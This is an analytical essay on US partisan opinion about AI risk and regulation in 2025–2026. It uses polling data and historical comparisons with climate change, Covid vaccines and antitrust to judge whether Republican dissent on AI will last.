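Trump voters differ from other Americans more over what the country should give up to reduce the danger from AI than over whether AI is dangerous. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll, published in mid-September, in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether the country should slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump voters in particular gave priority to staying ahead of China and other countries.

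In an earlier YouGov survey, reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 78 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. People can agree with that without expecting a catastrophe or thinking about one often, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republican voters regard the whole subject as a liberal invention.

A Trump voter who accepts Sacks's argument about China can, without contradiction, believe that AI might kill everyone and oppose slowing it down. Such a voter will object more to a pause, which could end the US lead, than to testing models before release, which takes little time.

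The polls roughly fit this pattern. Trump voters supported testing more than Harris voters did, at least when the White House was considering it. Republicans were 13 points less likely than Democrats to want more regulation in general, and 22 points less likely to say AI is developing too fast. Different pollsters asked these questions, so the order is only suggestive, but it implies that advocates would lose more Republicans by calling for a slowdown than by calling for inspections.

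Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), based on a poll published in May, reported that only 13 percent of Trump voters thought the federal government should stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies, but those who wanted broad principles might be content with the light national standard the White House proposed. The poll is therefore good evidence that Republican voters don't oppose all regulation on principle, but weaker evidence that they want the binding rules the companies oppose.

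### Which party voters trust on AI

A party owns an issue when voters trust it more than its rival on that issue. If Democrats owned the issue of AI, Republican politicians would have a reason to avoid the subject or to attack the Democratic position. If neither party owned it, politicians from either could still try to claim it, as Hawley has urged Republicans to do.

Most pollsters find that neither party has a clear advantage on AI. The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted an NBC News story on a March poll in which the parties were one point apart. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) had them level in June, and Pew found a one-point Republican edge in July. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, report that 51 percent of adults in the Pew survey agreed with neither party on AI. That was the highest share among the twelve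 issues Pew tested, well above the 33 percent for the federal deficit, which came second.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on September 29, is an outlier among the polls, giving Democrats a 13-point lead on AI.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, the same or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 33% neither, 24% about the same |
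| YouGov, June | 17% | 17% | about two-thirds chose no party |
| Pew, July | 22% | 23% | 51% neither |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 39% neither |
| Quinnipiac, September | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |

The results probably differ mainly because AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer and Quinnipiac did not. Quinnipiac's respondents could say there was no difference between the parties, but they had to volunteer it. People with no real opinion about the parties' AI policies will often name a party if the interviewer offers only two, usually the one they already prefer. Timing can't explain the difference, because the two polls took place at about the same time.

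Quinnipiac's other results support this explanation. Its respondents, all registered voters, preferred a Democratic House by 12 points, close to the Democrats' 13-point lead on AI. They also favored Democrats on all seven issues Quinnipiac asked about, including immigration, where Pew had found a Republican advantage in July. The lead on AI therefore seems to reflect the Democrats' strong standing that month more than a judgment about their AI policies.

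The explanation is incomplete, because among people who chose a party, 59 percent chose the Democrats in Quinnipiac's poll and 52 percent did in AP-NORC's. Some of that difference may exist because Quinnipiac sampled registered voters and AP-NORC sampled all adults. Democrats may have had a small advantage by the fall, but a large one would have appeared in AP-NORC's figures too.

Voters have reasons to reject both parties. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought that neither Trump's administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted the government to write new regulations. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, so a party that convincingly took up that position would appeal to many voters.

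According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026. That was the largest rise of any issue, though AI still ranked far below inflation, at 61 percent. The forecasters had argued that the parties would take sides once AI mattered to many voters. Consistent with that argument, the party gap in concern seems to have opened in the same year that AI became more important to voters. However, neither party clearly owned the issue yet.

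### Changed minds or changed membership

The share of Republicans who worry about AI can fall even if no individual becomes less worried. Suppose 59 of every 100 Republicans are worried, as in 2023, and 18 of the worried ones leave the party. That leaves 41 worried people among 82, or 50 percent, the share Pew found in 2025. The share would also fall to 50 percent if, instead, 18 people who weren't worried joined the party.

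That calculation also shows why changes in party membership are unlikely to explain most of the drop. Losing 18 of every 100 Republicans would be enough only if everyone who left was worried about AI. If 80 percent of those leaving were worried, 30 of every 100 Republicans would have to leave. Parties rarely lose or replace that many of their members in two years, so many Republicans must have changed their minds, though newcomers in 2024 may have contributed to the drop.

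Departures are a more plausible explanation for changes after 2025, because Trump has lost support among the voters least attached to his party. Pew divides Americans into nine groups according to their values. One of these, the Unconventional Right, voted overwhelmingly for Trump in 2024. Daniller and colleagues report that his approval in this group fell from 78 percent at the start of his term to 51 percent in July 2026. Among the more moderate Pragmatic and Polite Right, it fell from 50 to 34 percent.

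If people like these stopped calling themselves Republicans, those who remained would be more loyal to Trump and perhaps more inclined to accept his view of AI. Pew's weighting wouldn't correct for this, because it matches each party's share of the population at the time of the survey but doesn't hold the party's membership fixed. However, 29 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners disapproved of Trump in July, so disappointment with him doesn't necessarily drive people out of the party.

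Which of these happened makes little difference to the forecast, since views would line up with party either way. It matters more for what comes next, because Republicans who adopted Trump's view of AI might change their minds again under a different leader, while people who left the party would no longer be in it to respond to that leader.

Pollsters could tell whether voters changed their minds or changed parties by re-interviewing the same people and grouping them by the party they belonged to at the start. A cheaper method is to group people by their 2024 vote, as Politico and the Institute for Family Studies do. Some people misremember their vote, but because the vote itself can't change, a drop in worry among Trump's 2024 voters would mostly have to come from changed minds.

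## How long dissent lasts: climate change, vaccines and antitrust

A party often has supporters on both sides of a new issue until its leaders settle on a position. Republican dissent on AI could therefore fade even if every dissenter is sincere, and the disagreements of 2025 and 2026 may only reflect how new the issue is. Climate change is the best example of this pattern. Republicans argued openly about it in the 2000s, and within about four years most of the prominent ones who had wanted action had gone quiet or recanted. Covid vaccines fit the pattern badly, because many Republican voters rejected them even though their own president was proud of them. The populist right's campaign to break up technology companies did fade, but for reasons that may not apply to AI.

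### Republican support for climate action

Guber (2017) recounts in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that the Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 without a no vote. When Congress expanded the law in 1990, Senator Mitch McConnell voted for the expansion and Jim Inhofe cosponsored it in the House. McConnell later fought limits on carbon pollution as Republican leader. Inhofe, by then a senator, threw a snowball on the Senate floor in 2015 to cast doubt on global warming.

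Guber thinks the early support was "far wider than it was deep". Politicians in both parties went along with a wave of public concern while doing so carried little risk, then returned to their parties' usual positions when attention faded. This nearly reverses the AI forecasters' claim that parties take sides once an issue matters to many voters. If Guber's account applied to AI, growing public concern would protect Republican dissenters until voters lost interest. So far the forecasters' claim fits AI better, since the party gap seems to have opened in the year voters began paying attention.

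Some Republicans still favored limits on greenhouse gases in the 2000s. The best known was John McCain of Arizona, who wrote a bill with the Democrat Joe Lieberman. The Senate rejected it 55 to 43 in October 2003. AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003) shows that six Republicans voted for it and 45 against, and that President George W. Bush opposed it. "We've lost a big battle today, but we'll win over time," McCain said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003).

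Six Republican senators are known to have opposed the AI moratorium while it could still have passed, the same number as in McCain's group. McCain's group took the harder vote, because they supported binding limits on industry, while the moratorium's opponents only had to leave state laws alone. Early dissent on climate was therefore at least as strong as dissent on AI is now, but it later collapsed.

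By 2008 McCain's side seemed to be gaining. He won the Republican presidential nomination and ran an advertisement praising him for having "sounded the alarm on global warming". In another advertisement, Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker, agreed that the country had to act.

### How the support collapsed

In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to pollute. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* records 8 Republicans in favor and 168 against. The bill would have failed without the eight, and Grist (2009) reported that conservative commentators were already attacking them as the "Elite Eight". The Senate never passed the bill.

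Anchorage Daily News' *How the GOP came to view climate change as fake science* (2017), a reprinted New York Times investigation, describes how activists made it politically dangerous for Republicans to support climate action. Americans for Prosperity, a group funded by the Koch brothers, whose company refines oil, did much of this work. (The group now favors preempting state AI laws.) It drafted a one-sentence pledge to oppose any climate legislation that raised the government's net revenue. By Election Day 2010, 165 members of Congress and candidates had signed. Of the 92 new members elected that year, 83 were signers.

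Republicans who called for action on climate change lost donors or faced primary challengers. Tim Phillips, the president of Americans for Prosperity, said that Republican advertisements supporting green energy "disappeared" after 2010. Representative Fred Upton of Michigan, who had called climate change a serious problem, deleted references to it from his website while competing to chair the House energy committee. Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana lost his 2012 primary after 36 years in office. He and his opponents agreed that his views on climate contributed to his defeat, though he said there were other reasons.

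McCain and Gingrich also retreated from their 2008 positions on climate change. McCain called climate science "uncertain" during a difficult re-election campaign in 2010, according to The Daily Climate. Gingrich described his climate advertisement with Pelosi as "the dumbest thing" he had done in politics when he ran for president in 2011.

The punishment was less consistent than these stories suggest. In 2010, Inside Climate News' *Thriving Political Careers for GOP’s Turncoat “Cap and Tax 8”* found the eight House Republicans doing well, although one of them, Dave Reichert of Washington, had a primary opponent who said they had voted to enslave Americans. Another, Mike Castle of Delaware, lost a Senate primary that September. A few defeats were apparently enough to frighten other Republicans. Phillips said his group had wanted to show Republicans "that we were serious", and the AI industry's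 super PACs seem to have intended much the same lesson.

Many of the Republicans who went quiet had not changed their minds. Lugar said colleagues who privately wanted to act on climate change were reluctant to say so. If dissent on AI ended the same way, counting public statements would overstate how many Republicans had stopped worrying.

### The party gap among voters

Gallup has polled Americans about global warming often enough to show when the party gap opened. The figures below come from Dunlap's *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (2008) and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports a March 2026 poll.

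| Belief about global warming | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its effects have already begun | 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | +35 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | +54 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | +20 |
| | 2008 | 73% | 42% | +31 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | +62 |

In 1997, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that the effects of climate change had begun, but by 2008 they were 35 points apart. Most of that change came from Democrats, whose share rose by 30 points while the Republican share fell by 6. The whole gap opened before Americans for Prosperity's campaign, in years when McCain was the best-known Republican on the subject, so prominent dissenters did not keep voters from sorting by party. Dunlap wondered whether McCain's nomination would influence ordinary Republicans, but any effect it had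 did not last.

After 2008 Republicans' views on global warming changed more than Democrats' did, and they were still changing long after Republican leaders had settled on a position. In 2017, 18 percent of Republicans worried a great deal about global warming (Norman 2017, *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming*). By 2026 the figure was 6 percent, the lowest Gallup had found.

Pew's AI polls resemble the start of the climate series, with the two parties level in 2025. A 35-point gap on climate took 11 years to develop, so a small gap on AI in 2026 would not show that the parties' voters will stay close.

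### Why the parties divided over climate

Industry money is one explanation, and the decline of moderates is another. Guber points out that each party became more uniform on almost every subject during these years, so the split over climate was partly a result of that wider change. Republicans who wanted environmental laws had belonged to a moderate wing that hardly existed by the 1990s. The AI dissenters are better placed in this respect, because Hawley and Bannon come from a wing of the party that has been growing.

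Merkley and Stecula (2020) offer a third explanation in *Party Cues in the News*. They argue that many Republicans became skeptical of climate change as a backlash against Democrats who championed the issue. They combined nearly 200 polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, and found that Republican skepticism tracked what party leaders, especially Democrats, were saying in the news. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 people to check that these cues were a cause of the skepticism.

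If they are right, silence from Republican leaders will not keep Republican voters concerned about AI while Democrats talk about it constantly. President Barack Obama's second-term climate rules had a similar effect on politicians. He issued them without Congress, which Phillips said "hardened and broadened Republican opposition". The AI forecasters made the same argument about Biden's executive order. That argument will become more relevant once Democrats control Congress.

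Leaders don't have this much influence over every belief. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' doubts about warming depended heavily on political rhetoric, while their doubts about evolution were unrelated to it. This may be because people learn what they think about evolution in church. By the same reasoning, a religious objection to AI companions should outlast a change in the party's position, but an opinion about testing frontier models probably would not.

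The climate comparison is weakest on jobs. Limits on carbon threatened coal miners, and Trump's campaign made them a symbol of ordinary people whom Washington had sacrificed. In 2017 Bannon, then a White House adviser, told Trump that leaving the Paris climate agreement would keep a promise to his base. Bannon thinks AI itself threatens workers, so his populism leads him to support regulating it. That could change if Republicans came to see building data centers, like mining coal, as work that regulation threatens.

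The AI companies also disagree among themselves, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for restraint. This may help less than it seems to. The chief executives of General Electric and Apple, which each had more American employees than all the country's coal mines, urged Trump to stay in the Paris agreement, and he left anyway.

### Covid vaccines

Trump's administration paid for the rapid development of Covid vaccines. After leaving office he called them "one of the greatest achievements of mankind", according to Reuters' *White House says it is 'grateful' Trump got, promoted COVID-19 booster shot*. Some of his supporters booed when he recommended the vaccines at an Alabama rally in August 2021, NBC News reported. Supporters booed again in Dallas that December when he said he had received a booster, according to Thier (2021).

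By October 2021, party was a better predictor of whether an American adult had been vaccinated against COVID-19 than age, race, education or health insurance. KFF (2021), a health policy research organization, found that Republicans and people leaning Republican were about 41 percent of adults but 60 percent of the unvaccinated. Still, 59 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners had received at least one dose.

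Republican voters had therefore turned against their leader's achievement, but elite cues still mattered, because a Democratic president had taken over the vaccination campaign. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Politics in Public Health*, compared 2,711 counties before and after Biden's inauguration. The gap in daily vaccination rates for people aged 65 and over between Trump's and Biden's counties had been stable, but widened within days of Biden taking office. The effect was largest in counties that had voted for the same party in every presidential election since 2000.

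This gives some support to Judd Rosenblatt's suggestion that Republicans might have embraced the vaccines if Trump had been re-elected. But KFF found in September 2020, while Trump was still president, that most Republicans did not intend to get vaccinated.

Two experiments tested how far Trump could persuade people.

- In October 2020, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, asked nearly 15,000 people whether they would take a vaccine, and told some of them that Trump had endorsed it. Strong Republicans became more willing. Democrats became much less willing, so willingness fell by 9 points overall. By spring 2021 his endorsement no longer helped among people who were still unvaccinated, though by then the most easily persuaded had already had their shots.
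- In October 2021, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, spent almost $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They estimate that it produced about 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, but the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be close to zero. The video worked better in counties where Trump's support was less overwhelming.

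Trump's opinion was one influence among several, and the areas most loyal to him responded least when he contradicted what people there already believed. His dismissal of AI risk as a hoax may therefore not decide what Republican voters think about it. If he later came to support AI safety, they might not follow him on that either.

Dissent can also grow until it becomes policy, as it did with vaccines. In early 2026 Trump's second administration removed the Covid vaccine from the list recommended for all children. That January, KFF's *Poll* found that 79 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were confident the vaccine was safe for children. Trump never fought the vaccine dissenters very hard, an advantage that Hawley lacks. He told the booing crowd in Alabama that they had their freedoms.

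Opposition to vaccine mandates was wider than distrust of vaccines. In a September 2025 poll for Senate Republicans, which Solender and Curi obtained, half of Republicans at least somewhat supported Florida's plan to end all vaccine mandates, but 60 percent agreed that the benefits of childhood vaccines far outweigh the risks. Some must have held both views, much as some believe that AI is dangerous but oppose laws about it.

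### The revolt against Big Tech

The populist right's earlier campaign against technology companies relied on antitrust law, which lets the government sue monopolies and block mergers. Many conservatives believed that the companies censored them, and saw breakups as a good remedy. This aligned them with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and took Amazon and Meta to court. Vance praised her work when he was a senator. In April 2025 Bannon called her "one of the more important political figures in this country".

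By that November the alliance was breaking up, according to Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance*. The companies had paid Trump millions to settle disputes over content, donated to his White House ballroom and sent their executives to dinner with him. His Justice Department had just approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz. Khan was helping Zohran Mamdani, New York's left-wing mayor-elect, prepare for office, while Bannon wanted the government to investigate whether Mamdani was in the country legally.

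Brad Littlejohn of American Compass told Axios that the uncharitable explanation for the administration's change was that executives had befriended the White House and were now "pulling the strings". He said the charitable one was that AI is so new that officials wanted to pause and reconsider how to regulate technology at all.

Axios also noted that conservative lawmakers had mostly used antitrust to complain about speech, a complaint that became less pressing once the companies changed their behavior. The companies thus satisfied the main conservative grievance without becoming smaller. They could do the same with some objections to AI, for example by paying for the electricity that data centers use. They would find it harder to satisfy people who have lost jobs to AI, and gifts to the president would not make AI models easier to control.

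The president also has more power over antitrust than over AI law. He appoints the officials who decide whether to sue, so populists without influence in the White House could do little. Preempting state AI laws required an act of Congress, where populists had more allies.

### Where the parties kept agreeing

Republicans and Democrats have continued to agree on some issues, including suspicion of China and children's online safety. Axios found that interest in making products safer for children continued after the antitrust alliance collapsed. KFF found in 2026 that at least three in four Republicans and Democrats alike were confident that the measles and polio vaccines were safe.

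Defending the Chinese government, or a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself, would win a politician very few votes. Each party also has its own reasons for agreeing. For example, a Republican can oppose China as a communist power and a Democrat can oppose it over human rights. The measles and polio vaccines had a different advantage, because generations of parents had given them to their children before the parties began to argue about vaccines.

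The parties, or members of one party, can agree about a problem and still disagree about what to do, as Republicans do about selling chips to China. Catastrophic risk from AI is less protected from partisan division than either subject, because the president has already sided against the people worried about it.

### Four conditions for lasting dissent

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest four conditions under which dissent inside a party is more likely to last.

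| Condition | What would show it for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders have sent no settled cue | Leading Republican candidates for 2028 disagree about binding limits on frontier AI | Most Republican candidates sign a pledge against such limits |
| Dissenters have independent money and media | Conservative donors defend Republicans whom the industry's super PACs attack | Dissenters depend on a few donors from the AI safety movement |
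| Voters can see harm near home | Republicans who live near data centers, or whose employers have replaced staff with AI, want rules more than similar Republicans elsewhere | Their concern ends once companies cover local costs |
| Primary voters reward dissent | Republicans who side with AI companies lose primaries because of it | Dissenters lose primaries, as Lugar did |

Trump and Thune have contradicted each other about whether the threat from AI is real, so the party's position was still unsettled in late 2026. It could harden quickly. The climate pledge turned a disputed question into a test of loyalty in about two years. Democrats can also unintentionally signal to Republicans which side to take. If Republican concern fell after a Democratic Congress passed an AI bill, that would fit Merkley and Stecula's account of climate opinion.

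Republicans who supported climate action had few donors of their own and little support from conservative broadcasters. Republicans who criticize AI can reach Bannon's audience, and Public First spends money on candidates who favor safeguards. But Humans First began with a loan from an AI safety group, so there is less evidence of independent conservative funding than of independent conservative media support.

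Visible harm is likely to sustain dissent only if people blame it on the thing that a law would restrict. The partisan vaccination gap remained even though, by the fall of 2021, Covid was killing people in heavily pro-Trump counties at nearly three times the rate in heavily pro-Biden ones, according to figures that Larsen and colleagues cite. People can easily blame a data center next door, and fairly easily blame a chatbot that a child used every night. Catastrophic risk from AI is more like climate change, because it has no local victims until the catastrophe happens. Republican dissent about children and electricity bills could therefore last for years while dissent about frontier AI faded.

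There is little evidence about primary voters. Doug Fiefia's victory in Utah is encouraging for dissenters, but it was a single state senate primary. The 2028 Republican presidential primaries would be a better test if Hawley ran against Vance, because voters would have to choose between two populists who disagree about the AI industry.
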